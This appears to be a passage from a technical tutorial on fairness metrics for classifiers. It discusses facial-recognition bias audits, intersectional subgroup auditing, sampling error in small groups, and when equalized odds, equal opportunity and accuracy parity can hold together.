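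Gender Shades grouped people by skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many skin colours. Default camera settings also suit lighter skin, so skin type might affect the software directly. A dermatologist graded each portrait on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to assess skin cancer risk. Grades one to three counted as lighter and four to six as darker.

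| Share misclassified (%) | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker-skinned people | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter-skinned people | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

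For IBM's product, the accuracy gap was 14.7 points between the sexes and 19.2 points between skin types, but 34.4 points between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. For Face++, darker skin lowered accuracy only among women.

The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which is the share of faces labelled female that were not women's. But the published numbers are consistent with one another only if the error rate is the share of each group that the software misclassified, as in the table. The software predicts sex, so everyone in a group such as darker-skinned women has the same true label. Accuracy for darker-skinned women is therefore the same as the TPR for recognising women among darker-skinned people, and comparing groups of women by accuracy or by TPR gives the same result.

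Portraits from the European parliaments tended to be sharper, which might have explained some of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the 437 South African members, whose portraits were similar in quality and whose skin types varied most. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this group and made no other mistakes. Buolamwini and Gebru did not conclude that skin colour itself was the cause, because darker skin could go along with facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

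The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) is a more recent audit by Britain's measurement institute. It evaluates the software that British police use to match an image of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, against custody photographs in the Police National Database. The test compared pictures of 401 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, with about 180,000 custody images divided equally among Asian, Black and white men and women. The software returned a candidate only if the similarity score passed a threshold.

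In this test, the TPR is the share of searches for someone in the database that returned that person, and the FPR is the share of searches for someone not in the database that returned anyone. The table gives both at a threshold of 0.8.

| | Volunteers | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53 | 99.2% | 3.0% |
| Asian men | 45 | 99.6% | 5.3% |
| Black women | 60 | 99.4% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 51 | 98.9% | 0.4% |
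| White women | 82 | 98.6% | 0.1% |
| White men | 86 | 98.8% | 0.0% |

The FPR was 3.8% for women, 1.5% for men, and 5.5% for Black people overall. You can't tell from these figures that a search was about 25 times as likely to produce a false match for a Black woman as for a Black man. Among Asian people, men had a higher rate than women, the reverse of the overall pattern, though that difference could be due to chance. Testing for equal opportunity would not have exposed the problem, because the TPRs are within one percentage point of each other.

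The audit reports no overall accuracy, and the accuracy gap would depend on how often the person sought is in the database. If the person is there in half the searches, accuracy is 94.8% for Black women and 99.3% for Black men. If the person is there in nine searches out of ten, accuracy is 98.5% and 99.0%, so the gap almost disappears with the same software.

It also matters whether the groups consist of the people in the submitted photographs or the people falsely matched to them. A false match mainly harms the person whose custody image is wrongly returned from the database, who may become a suspect. That person is usually of the same ethnicity and sex as the person in the submitted photograph, who suffers little harm. When the submitted photographs were evenly balanced across groups and the threshold was 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false candidates and white men 4%.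 When the laboratory reweighted the photographs to match police arrests, the shares became 9% and 29%, because most people the police arrest are white men.

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, replied in its *Summary* (2025) that trained staff check every match by eye. It has also bought a different algorithm, which testers found could run at settings without significant demographic differences. The audited algorithm was an old version, and its maker told the trade site Biometric Update that later upgrades had greatly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

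### Why equality carries upwards and not downwards

In the police audit, the false positive rate of 5.5% for Black people is close to the weighted average of the rates for 60 Black women (9.9%) and 51 Black men (0.4%). Every larger group's rate is an average of its subgroups' rates in this way, and *Intersectional Fairness* (Filippi, Zannone and Koshiyama, 2023) generalizes this in a theorem covering all levels of combination.

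Take any group made up of cells that do not overlap. Let cell j contain nⱼ people and let aⱼ be the classifier's accuracy for them. The classifier is right about nⱼ × aⱼ people in that cell, so its accuracy for the merged group is

A = (n₁a₁ + n₂a₂ + … + nₖaₖ) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ).

A merged group's accuracy is the average of its cells' accuracies, weighted by the number of people in each, so it lies between the lowest and highest of them. If all the cells have the same accuracy, every merged group has that accuracy too. If the cells differ, the accuracies of two merged groups differ by at most the gap between the most and least accurate cells. Further merging can narrow the range of accuracies but cannot widen it.

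Equal accuracy on each attribute separately doesn't guarantee equal accuracy across their intersections. In the health service example, accuracy is 80% for every area and both sexes, but 90% for some combinations of area and sex and 70% for others.

The same proof works for the TPR if we replace nⱼ with the number of truly positive people in each cell, and for the FPR if we use the number of truly negative people. The rates must be equal across all the cells, not just across races within each clinic.

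The theorem reduces the number of groups an auditor has to check. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 59,049 groups if each attribute can be either specified or left open, but only 1,024 of these are finest cells, which specify all ten. Equality across those 1,024 guarantees equality across the rest.

Merging cells can change balanced accuracy even when every cell has the same value, because the merged TPR weights cells by their number of ill people and the merged TNR weights them by their number of healthy people. Suppose one cell has 90 ill and 10 healthy people, with a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 60%. Another has 10 ill and 90 healthy people, with a TPR of 60% and a TNR of 100%. Each cell has a balanced accuracy of 80%, but the merged group has 96%. An auditor who finds equal balanced accuracy in every cell still has to check the larger groups.

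### Groups on a list, or every group a rule can describe

One way to choose combinations is to list them before the test, as the National Physical Laboratory did with its six cells of ethnicity and sex. The other is to choose a type of rule and protect every group that a rule of that type can define. Kearns and colleagues give the example of Facebook's hate speech policy, which protected any group defined by combining protected attributes, such as race, sex and religion, so Black women counted as a protected group in their own right. With eight attributes, there are 256 ways to choose which to combine.

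Nobody can protect every conceivable group. The people whom a classifier gets wrong also form a group, and its accuracy for them is zero. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the groups to those that a fairly simple rule over protected attributes can describe. One kind of rule requires several attributes together, and another adds up weighted attributes and compares the total with a cut-off. Their condition for false positives is that, for every such group g,

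(share of the population that is in g and truly negative) × |FPR in g − overall FPR| ≤ γ,

where γ is a small tolerance. They define similar conditions for the FNR and for the share of people who get a yes.

The first factor makes the guarantee weaker for smaller groups. With γ = 0.01, a group whose truly negative members make up half the population may have an FPR up to two percentage points from the overall rate. If they make up 5%, the gap may be up to 20 points, and if they make up 1%, any FPR is acceptable. Kobayashi and Nakao object that this ignores discrimination against the minorities who need protection. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* restates the requirement without the size factor, which makes it much stricter. Kearns and colleagues defend the factor because nobody can reliably estimate a rate for a handful of people.

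An auditor needs the classifier's decisions, the protected attributes and, for error rates, the true labels, but not the other data that the classifier uses. The hard part is finding an unfairly treated group. If some group gets a yes unusually often, knowing who belongs to it helps predict the classifier's decisions. Looking for an unfairly treated group is therefore equivalent to looking for a rule that predicts decisions from protected attributes. Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient method can always succeed. Ordinary learning methods often succeed in practice, but a search that finds nothing does not prove that no such group exists.

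Their training method repeats this search over many rounds. In each round, one procedure finds the group with the worst violation and attaches a penalty to it, and another chooses a classifier that does well given the penalties so far. The final model picks one of these classifiers at random for each decision. Kearns and colleagues tried a simplified version on data about American communities and crime, with 18 protected attributes. It approximately equalised the FPR over every group that a weighted sum of those attributes could define, and its predictions were still useful.

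They did not study accuracy parity, but the same search would work for it. The auditor would look for a rule that predicts whether a decision was correct, rather than whether it was a yes. In the health service, each cell holds a quarter of the patients and its accuracy differs from the overall accuracy by ten percentage points, so the size-weighted difference is 0.025. The classifier would pass with a tolerance of 0.03 and fail with one of 0.02.

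Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, also protect every group that a learnable rule can identify, but they do not aim at equality. Their classifier first gives each person a score f between 0 and 1. Multiaccuracy requires that, for every test function c in a chosen collection,

average of c(x) × (f(x) − y(x)) ≤ α,

where x is a person's data, y is the true label and α is a tolerance. If c is 1 for members of a group and 0 for others, and the collection also contains its negative, the condition limits how far the group's average score can be from its base rate, again weighted by size.

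This guarantee is weaker than its name suggests. If half of a group is ill and everyone in it gets a score of 0.5, the scores are unbiased but don't distinguish the ill from the healthy. Kim and colleagues prove that the scores are also accurate for a group if the collection contains a function that nearly reproduces the true labels within that group. The group's error rate is then at most 2(α + τ) ÷ γ, where τ measures how far that function is from the labels and γ here is the group's share of the population. With α and τ both at 0.01, the bound is 8% for a group that makes up half the population and 40% for one that makes up a tenth.

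The method takes the classifier's scores and a fairly small labelled sample from the population of interest. It needs no access to the classifier's internals.

1. Split people into those whom the original classifier labels yes and those whom it labels no.
2. Fit a simple model, such as a decision tree, to the errors f − y, over everyone and within each half.
3. If the model finds a pattern larger than α, adjust the scores in the direction that removes it.
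4. Repeat, ideally with fresh data, until no such pattern remains.

Kim and colleagues tested this on predicting sex from photographs, on a partly synthetic medical diagnosis task and on predicting income. Accuracy rose for the groups that the original models served badly, although the procedure did not use race or sex labels. It relied on other features correlated with them. They also proved that the error rate cannot rise much for a group that the classifier already served well, provided that the auditing model can identify the group. The method does not close the gap between groups if one of them is harder to predict, so a city that requires accuracy parity would still have to check for it separately.

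### Who draws up the list?

The people who commission or carry out a test usually choose its groups. The National Physical Laboratory used Asian, Black and white people because they are the largest groups in both the national population and arrest records. Its results have no separate row for the 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity. *FairCompass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a visual tool in which the practitioner auditing a model creates the subgroups, with suggestions from the software. Neither approach gives the choice to the people in the groups.

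Communities leave even more room for choice, because no statute lists them. Suppose four neighbourhoods of equal size have accuracies of 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%. A city that pairs the first with the second and the third with the fourth gets two districts at 90% and 70%. If it pairs the first with the fourth and the second with the third, both districts are at 80% and accuracy parity holds exactly. The classifier makes the same decision about every resident under both maps. Someone who wants the classifier to pass can often find a map on which it does, and by the merging property, merging districts never makes the gap larger.

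In a second police audit, the system's accuracy differed significantly between groups under one way of grouping the data but not under another. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes a test in which volunteers walked about ten times each past cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist, at three sites in London and Cardiff on five dates. At the threshold that some police deployments have used, the TPR ranged from 86% for white men to 94% for Black men, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the same walks were grouped by date and place, the TPR ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on a day at Piccadilly Circus, and that difference was significant.

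The groupings are also correlated. More Black volunteers came on the Piccadilly Circus date than on the others, so part of the difference between ethnic groups reflects the day and the place.

Setting the list of groups before anyone sees the results prevents the most obvious manipulation. Choosing small neighbourhoods rather than large districts also helps, because equality across neighbourhoods implies equality across the districts they make up. But finer groups contain fewer people, so the measurements are less reliable.

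### How much of a gap is chance?

If a classifier's true accuracy for a subgroup is p and the test includes n of its members, the measured accuracy varies from one sample to another with a standard deviation of

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

With a group of 50 people and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 5.7 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval is about ±11 points. The measured figure could easily be 70% or 90%.

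Comparing the best subgroup with the worst magnifies the effect of chance. If 20 subgroups of 50 people all have a true accuracy of exactly 80%, the highest and lowest measured accuracies will differ by about 21 points on average, because the extremes of 20 independent measurements are on average about 3.7 standard deviations apart. An auditor who reports only this gap would wrongly conclude that the classifier is seriously unfair.

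Estimating accuracy to within ±2 points takes about 1,540 people in each subgroup. Even then, 20 subgroups with the same true accuracy would show an average gap of nearly four points between the highest and lowest measured accuracy, which is about the largest gap that Duan and colleagues' tolerance of δ = 0.02 can allow. Estimating true positive rates takes even more people, because only those who are truly positive count. If a fifth of a 50-person subgroup is ill, its true positive rate is based on ten patients and is uncertain by roughly 25 points either way.

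Combining attributes quickly leaves few records in each group. If 50,000 records spread evenly over the 1,024 cells that ten yes-or-no attributes create, each cell has about 49 people, and chance alone produces a gap of well over 30 points between the best and worst cells. One response, in Kearns and colleagues' definition, is to weight each subgroup's gap by its size. A 50-person subgroup in a sample of 1,000 has a weight of 0.05, which shrinks a chance error of 5.7 points to less than 0.3. They can therefore audit very many groups with the same data, but learn little about the smallest.

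Repeated tests on the same people add less information than the same number of tests on different people. The 2025 police audit ran nearly ten searches for absent people per volunteer, or close to 600 for the 60 Black women. If these were independent, the standard error of the 9.9% FPR would be about 1.2 points. The National Physical Laboratory reports 2.6 points, presumably because a woman whom the software mistakes for someone else in one photograph is likely to be misidentified in the next. The 95% interval is therefore about 5% to 15%, still far above the 0.4% FPR for Black men.

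In the 2026 live test, seven false alerts came from three volunteers at a threshold of 55. The published rates imply that one Black woman accounted for five of them. The laboratory treats a system as equitable when differences are not statistically significant, and the system passed at this threshold. But a test with fewer people finds fewer significant differences, so almost any system will pass if the sample is small enough. At thresholds of 50 and below, where there were more false alerts, the differences by ethnicity and sex were significant.

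Testing many pairs of groups can lead to the opposite mistake, finding a difference where none exists. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the conventional 5% level. The laboratory did not correct for this in either audit. The 2025 gap between Black women and Black men would remain significant after a strict correction for 50 comparisons, because its probability under chance was below 0.1%.

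Filippi and colleagues suggest looking at the spread of measured rates across all the subgroups. If a classifier treats everyone alike, the variance of these rates should be p(1 − p) ÷ n, where p is the shared rate and n is the number of people in each subgroup. The variance should halve each time equal-sized subgroups are merged in pairs. Any spread beyond that is a sign of real differences, even when no single subgroup stands out.

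The same comparison can also improve the individual estimates, through a method called shrinkage or partial pooling. Suppose 20 subgroups of 50 people have an average accuracy of 80%, and their measured accuracies have a variance of 0.0064. Chance accounts for 0.0032, or half, so the best estimate for each subgroup is halfway between its measured accuracy and the average. A subgroup with a measured accuracy of 68% gets an estimate of 74%, and its 95% interval narrows from about ±11 points to about ±8. If chance explained all the variance, the estimate for every subgroup would be 80%.

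Shrinkage lowers the average estimation error over all subgroups, but it can hide poor accuracy in the small subgroups that intersectional audits are meant to protect. It pulls a badly served subgroup's estimate towards the average, and the smaller the subgroup, the stronger the pull. The auditor should therefore report the measured figure and its interval beside the pooled estimate.

A more elaborate version predicts each cell's accuracy from its attributes, so that all women contribute to the estimate for urban women. A model that only adds an effect for sex to an effect for area would predict 80% for all four cells in the health service, because accuracy there is 80% for each sex and each area. Adding a separate term for each combination would reveal the gap if there were enough data, but with little data, shrinkage removes most of that term.

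Collecting more people from small groups avoids the problem. Buolamwini and Gebru chose their parliaments for this reason, and the group of British volunteers was also deliberately balanced. If a subgroup makes up 1% of a population, a random sample of 5,000 contains only about 50 of its members. An auditor who recruits 1,540 members directly gets an estimate accurate to within two percentage points.

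## Can equal accuracy and equal opportunity hold for the same groups?

A hospital that audits its classifier by race may want it to be equally accurate for Black and white patients and equally likely to flag those who are ill in each group. Both criteria can hold even when illness is more common in one group, but the false positive rate, the share of healthy people flagged, then usually differs between the groups. Researchers have published contradictory claims about whether the false positive rates can be equal as well.

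### The condition for both

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 patients each, with 500 ill patients in A and 100 in B. A classifier flags 80% of the ill and 30% of the healthy in both groups. Gupta and colleagues use the same base rates and error rates for an invented detector in their criticism of equalized odds.

| | Ill and flagged | Ill and missed | Healthy and flagged | Healthy and not flagged | Accuracy |
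|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 100 | 150 | 350 | 75% |
| Group B | 80 | 20 | 270 | 630 | 71% |

Equal opportunity holds, but accuracy is four points lower in B. B has 400 fewer ill patients than A, so at a TPR of 80% the classifier makes 320 fewer correct decisions about ill people there. It makes only 280 more correct decisions about healthy people, which leaves B 40 correct decisions short of A. If the false alarms in B fall from 270 to 230, accuracy is 75% in both groups and both criteria hold. The FPR is then 25.6% in B and 30% in A.

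The general condition follows from the accuracy formula. Write p for a group's base rate and t for the TPR that the groups share. Accuracy is equal when

p(A) × t + (1 − p(A)) × TNR(A) = p(B) × t + (1 − p(B)) × TNR(B).

Solving for TNR(B) and subtracting TNR(A) gives

TNR(B) − TNR(A) = (p(A) − p(B)) × (t − TNR(A)) ÷ (1 − p(B)).

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.4 × 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 4.4 percentage points, which is the drop in B's FPR from 30% to 25.6%. The right-hand side is zero, and the two groups' FPRs are equal, only if the base rates are equal or the TPR equals A's TNR. Otherwise, the group with the lower base rate needs the lower FPR if the classifier recognises ill people in A more reliably than healthy ones, and the higher FPR if it recognises healthy people more reliably.

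*Maximal Fairness* (Defrance and De Bie, 2023) counts a combination of fairness criteria as possible only if the classifier's results can still vary over some range while meeting them, and only if this holds for a range of unequal base rates. This rules out combinations that can be met only by one useless classifier or only when the groups happen to have the same base rate. Equal opportunity and accuracy parity can be combined under this definition, as can every other pair of the seven criteria the paper examines.

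The table shows the FPR that a group needs at a common TPR of 80%, for three levels of accuracy.

| Base rate | FPR for 75% accuracy | FPR for 80% accuracy | FPR for 85% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.6% | 20% | 14.4% |
| 30% | 27.1% | 20% | 12.9% |
| 50% | 30.0% | 20% | 10.0% |
| 70% | 36.7% | 20% | 3.3% |
| 90% | 70.0% | 20% | impossible |

If a classifier detects 80% of ill people and is 75% accurate in both groups, a healthy person has a 26% chance of a false alarm in the group where 10% are ill and a 70% chance in the group where 90% are ill. The difference is so large because the second group has few healthy members, so their error rate has to change a lot to move the group's accuracy. The classifier can be at most 82% accurate in that group, even if it never raises a false alarm, which is why one cell in the table is impossible.

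Of the five other criteria that Defrance and De Bie considered, only equal false positive rates can be combined with equal opportunity and accuracy parity. Equal selection rates, the measure behind the four-fifths rule, fail because a group's accuracy plus its selection rate is 2 × p × t + 1 − p, where p is the base rate and t is the true positive rate. This sum is the same at different base rates only if t is exactly 50%. When base rates differ, an employer who wanted all three would therefore have to reject half the qualified applicants in every group.

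### What the ROC curve allows

In the algebra, the error rates can be chosen freely, but in practice they depend on how well the classifier's scores separate ill people from healthy ones. A group's ROC curve gives the lowest FPR that the classifier can reach at each TPR. In the example, cutting B's false alarms from 270 to 230 while still finding 80 of its 100 ill patients is possible only if B's curve allows it. If 30% is already B's lowest FPR at that TPR, B's accuracy can't rise, and accuracy can be equalized only by raising A's FPR from 30% to 38%. This lowers A's accuracy to 71% and gives 40 more healthy people in A a false alarm, without helping anyone in B.

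The group that is easier to predict can also have fewer ill members. Suppose that half of A and 10% of B are ill, and that at a TPR of 80% the lowest possible FPR is 30% for A and 10% for B. The best accuracy at that TPR is then 75% for A and 89% for B, so equal accuracy at the same TPR requires lowering B's accuracy to 75%. If B has 1,000 members, this raises the number of false alarms among its healthy members from 90 to 230, adding 140 avoidable ones.

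One way to produce these errors is to choose two in every nine people in B at random, ignore their scores, and flag each of them with a probability of 80%. B's ill members still have an 80% chance of being flagged, so the TPR does not change. Its healthy members now have a 25.6% chance, because a random draw replaces a fairly good prediction for some of them.

A different common TPR can sometimes avoid such deliberate errors. If the classifier flags nobody, accuracy is 50% in A and 90% in B. If it flags everybody, accuracy is 50% in A and 10% in B. As the common TPR rises from zero to 100%, accuracy in B therefore goes from higher than in A to lower. If the ROC curves are continuous and the classifier can find every ill person only by flagging everyone, the accuracies must be equal at some TPR in between, with both groups on their curves.

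But that point may be worse for most people. Suppose the scores of ill and healthy people in each group follow bell curves of equal width, spaced so that a TPR of 80% gives the FPRs above, 30% in A and 10% in B. The two groups then have equal accuracy at a TPR of about 97%, where the FPR is about 69% in A and 40% in B. Accuracy there is about 64% in both groups, compared with 75% when the classifier makes deliberate errors in B, although the classifier misses far fewer ill people.

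Equal opportunity can also remove all the benefit of using a classifier. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) proves that for some sources of data, no classifier with equal TPRs is more accurate than one that gives everybody the same answer. For example, suppose two groups are the same size, 40% of one and 60% of the other are ill, and the classifier has no information that separates ill from healthy people within either group. The most accurate rule flags nobody in the first group and everybody in the second. It is 60% accurate for both, so accuracy parity holds, but the TPRs are 0% and 100%.

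To equalise the TPRs, the classifier has to flag the same share of each group at random. Its overall accuracy is then 50% whatever that share is, the same as flagging everybody. If accuracy must also be equal across the groups, the share has to be one half, so the only classifier that meets both criteria is a coin toss, which nobody would want to use. The paper leaves open whether such conflicts arise only when the data are already unfair in some sense. If so, the case for equal opportunity would be stronger.

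### Adding an equal false positive rate

Someone who objects to groups having different false positive rates can ask for both equalized odds and accuracy parity. In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) called the compatibility of these criteria an open question and concluded that both can hold.

Their argument starts from the error rate, which is one minus accuracy. A group's error rate is p × FNR + (1 − p) × FPR. Under equalized odds, the FNR and the FPR are the same in both groups, so subtracting one group's error rate from the other's leaves

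accuracy gap = |p(A) − p(B)| × |FPR − FNR|.

In the example, the base rates differ by 40 points, the FPR is 30% and the FNR is 20%, so the accuracy gap is 0.4 × 0.1, or four points. Harbour Clinic and Hill Clinic have base rates 30 points apart and error rates of 10% and 20%, so their gap is three points. The gap is zero if the base rates are equal or if the FPR equals the FNR. The FNR is one minus the TPR, so the FPR and FNR are equal when the TPR equals the TNR, as in the 80% column of the table.

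The formula also shows how close a classifier comes to meeting both criteria. Under equalized odds, if the accuracy gap may be at most four points, the FPR and FNR can differ by up to ten points when the base rates are 40 points apart, and by up to 40 points when the base rates are ten points apart. The two criteria therefore rarely conflict seriously when groups have similar base rates.

A ROC curve has exactly one point where the FPR equals the FNR. For the bell-curve scores described above, both rates at that point are about 25% for A and 14% for B. Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same pair of rates, and A cannot do better than 25% on both. B's rates must therefore also be 25%, which again means making avoidable errors. Everyone then has a 75% chance of a correct decision, regardless of their group or whether they are ill.

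Requiring equal error rates for ill and healthy people is attractive, but it can greatly reduce accuracy where few people are ill. A classifier that flags nobody in B is 90% accurate. The requirement lowers that to 75%, because the healthy majority must be falsely flagged at the same rate as the ill minority is missed. Whether the loss matters depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

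### Training a network for both criteria

Zhao and colleagues also built CFAIR, a training method that aims to meet both criteria. It suits situations where the developer knows people's protected attributes during training but not when the classifier is in use, so methods that correct each group's decisions afterwards can't be applied.

CFAIR trains several neural networks together.

1. An encoder turns each person's data into a list of numbers, called a representation.
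2. A classifier predicts the label from the representation.
3. An adversary tries to guess the protected group of truly negative people from their representations.
4. Another adversary does the same for truly positive people.

The encoder learns to help the classifier and mislead the adversaries, and a parameter λ sets the weight given to misleading them. If people with the same true label have the same distribution of representations in both groups, any classifier that uses only the representations satisfies equalized odds. Each adversary works within a single label because one adversary applied to everybody together would push the groups towards equal selection rates, which conflicts with accurate prediction when base rates differ.

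Equalized odds alone does not make accuracy equal, so CFAIR also changes what the classifier tries to minimise. Ordinary training reduces the overall error rate. CFAIR reduces the sum of the FPR and the FNR, which Zhao and colleagues call the balanced error rate. In practice it weights each training example by the inverse of how common its label is. They prove that for any classifier

accuracy gap ≤ |p(A) − p(B)| × (FPR + FNR) + 2 × equalized odds gap,

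where the equalized odds gap is the larger of the groups' differences in FPR and in TPR. Driving both terms on the right towards zero therefore drives the accuracy gap towards zero. The bound can be loose. In the example above it allows a gap of 20 points, while the actual gap is four. Minimising the sum of the two error rates does not force them to be equal either, although it discourages a classifier from achieving a low overall error by neglecting the rarer label.

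Zhao and colleagues tested CFAIR on two standard datasets whose groups have different base rates.

| | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Label to predict | Income of at least $50,000 | Reoffending within two years |
| Groups | Men and women | White and Black defendants |
| Base rates | 31.0% and 11.3% | 40.0% and 52.9% |
| Base rate overall | 24.6% | 46.7% |
| People in the test set | 15,060 | 1,852 |

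The experiments compared CFAIR with a network that had no fairness term, a method aimed at equal selection rates, and LAFTR, an earlier method with one adversary. They also included CFAIR-EO, a variant that keeps CFAIR's two adversaries but trains the classifier on ordinary error.

On the Adult data, every method except CFAIR had an accuracy gap of about 12 points between men and women. CFAIR's gap fell almost to zero at the largest λ. CFAIR-EO and LAFTR came close to equalized odds but kept the large accuracy gap, as the formula predicts. Under exact equalized odds, a 12-point accuracy gap with base rates nearly 20 points apart would mean that the FPR and the FNR differed by about 60 points. These classifiers presumably missed most people with high incomes and had few false positives.

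CFAIR achieved equal accuracy but made more errors overall. Zhao and colleagues report that training with the balanced error rate can greatly reduce accuracy on the Adult dataset, and the sum of the men's and women's error rates confirmed this. Low earners outnumber high earners in Adult by about three to one, so the balanced error rate counts one missed high earner as much as about three false positives. A network trained this way will accept many false positives to avoid a few misses. If its false positive and false negative rates are equal, it is more accurate than a classifier that always predicts a low income only if both rates are below 24.6%.

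On the COMPAS data, CFAIR reduced both the accuracy gap and the equalized odds gap. All the fairness methods lost accuracy as λ rose, but CFAIR lost the least. The two labels are almost equally common in this dataset, so the balanced error rate is close to the ordinary one and the weighting reduces accuracy only a little. CFAIR-EO did slightly worse on both fairness and accuracy. The test set has only about 900 subjects of each race, which gives a measured accuracy gap a standard error of about two points, so small differences between the methods could be due to chance.

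The two datasets suggest that the loss from combining equalized odds with accuracy parity depends heavily on how rare the positive label is. Two datasets are too few to establish this, but the arithmetic also suggests it.

### A claimed impossibility

Gupta and colleagues state a theorem that contradicts these results. According to the theorem, equalized odds and accuracy parity can hold together only if all groups have the same base rate or the model predicts at random.

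Their proof begins correctly, by writing each group's accuracy in terms of a shared TPR and a shared FPR. They then identify two cases in which the accuracies agree, equal base rates and TPR + FPR = 1, but wrongly describe the second as equivalent to random prediction.

A classifier that guesses at random flags ill and healthy people at the same rate, so its TPR equals its FPR. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, derive TPR = FPR as the condition for combining equalized odds with equal selection rates when base rates differ. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) analyse the known conflict between these two criteria again in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*. The condition TPR + FPR = 1 instead means that the TPR equals the TNR, so the classifier is equally good at recognising ill and healthy people.

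The table compares four classifiers in groups with base rates of 50% and 10%.

| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good on ill and healthy people | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Flags 80% of people at random | 80% | 80% | 50% | 26% |
| Tosses a fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

All four classifiers satisfy equalized odds. The one with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% is 80% accurate at any base rate, so it also satisfies accuracy parity, and it is far better than guessing. The perfect classifier also has TPR + FPR = 1, so by the proof's reasoning it would be random. When base rates differ, a classifier that flags 80% of people at random fails accuracy parity. Random guessing then satisfies both criteria only if it flags exactly half of everyone.

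In the case the authors call random, the proof's algebra gives each group an accuracy equal to the TPR. Nothing in the derivation limits the TPR to 50%, so the classifier need not be random.

Their other theorem uses a measure called False Positive and Negative Error Disparity, which adds up how far each group's FPR and FNR are from the overall rates. The measure is zero only when every group has the same FPR and the same FNR, which is equalized odds again. According to this theorem, accuracy parity is then possible only with equal base rates, with no exception for random prediction. The same classifier, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%, is a counterexample.

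The proof fails at its last step. After setting the two accuracies equal, Gupta and colleagues arrive at an equation from which the FPR and the FNR have disappeared. With n for the number of people in a group, it simplifies to

n(A) × n(B) = n(B) × n(A).

The paper concludes that the equation holds only when the base rates are equal, but the two sides are identical, so it holds for any base rates.

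Zhao and colleagues' formula gives the correct conditions, which are equal base rates or an FPR equal to the FNR. Defrance and De Bie independently reach the same conclusion. They list equal TPRs, equal FPRs and equal accuracy as one of the five combinations of three criteria that are possible when base rates differ.

Gupta and colleagues' practical warning is still sound, because a detector trained in the ordinary way on a rare label usually has a much higher FNR than FPR, as the Adult results suggest. Someone who equalises the TPR and the FPR across groups and then assumes that accuracy is also equal may be wrong by many percentage points. A developer can reduce this gap by moving the classifier towards equal error rates for positive and negative cases and accepting the drawbacks.

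### The same question for balanced accuracy

Any classifier that meets equalized odds also has equal balanced accuracy across groups. Balanced accuracy, which Gupta and colleagues measured in their experiment, is the mean of the TPR and the TNR. In the example with TPRs of 80% and FPRs of 30%, it is 75% in both groups, although plain accuracy is 75% in one and 71% in the other.

Two groups can have equal balanced accuracy without having equal TPRs or TNRs. For example, a group with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 60% has the same balanced accuracy as a group with a TPR of 60% and a TNR of 90%. Two groups with equal balanced accuracy that also satisfy equal opportunity have the same TPR, so they must have the same TNR. Equal opportunity and equal balanced accuracy together are therefore equivalent to equalized odds.

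The choice between plain and balanced accuracy determines which healthy people get false alarms. Lowering B's false positive rate to 25.6% equalised plain accuracy at 75%, but raised B's balanced accuracy to 77% while A's stayed at 75%. An auditor using plain accuracy would therefore pass the adjusted classifier and fail the original, while one using balanced accuracy would do the opposite.

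## Can both hold when communities and protected groups overlap?

Most neighbourhoods contain people of more than one race, so a city that wants equal accuracy across neighbourhoods and equal true positive rates (TPRs) across races is grouping the same residents in two ways. Both criteria can hold exactly, whatever the base rates. Two communities that each contain two races make four cells, each with its own TPR and false positive rate (FPR), and equal accuracy and equal opportunity put only two conditions on these eight rates. This leaves more freedom than when both criteria apply to the same groups. But meeting both can lower accuracy a lot, and a single cell can still be treated very badly.

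### A coin toss meets both criteria

A classifier that ignores the data and flags each person on the toss of a fair coin is right half the time in every community and flags half of the ill people of every race. It satisfies both accuracy parity and equal opportunity, so a classifier that meets both always exists. The important question is how much better than a coin toss such a classifier can be.

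The coin has to be fair, as it does when both criteria apply to the same groups, because flagging people at random at any rate other than one half gives different accuracies in communities with different base rates. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *FedFACT* that a classifier that gives everybody the same label meets equal opportunity both across a network and inside each institution. This shows that the criteria they study can hold together, but such a classifier fails accuracy parity when base rates differ.

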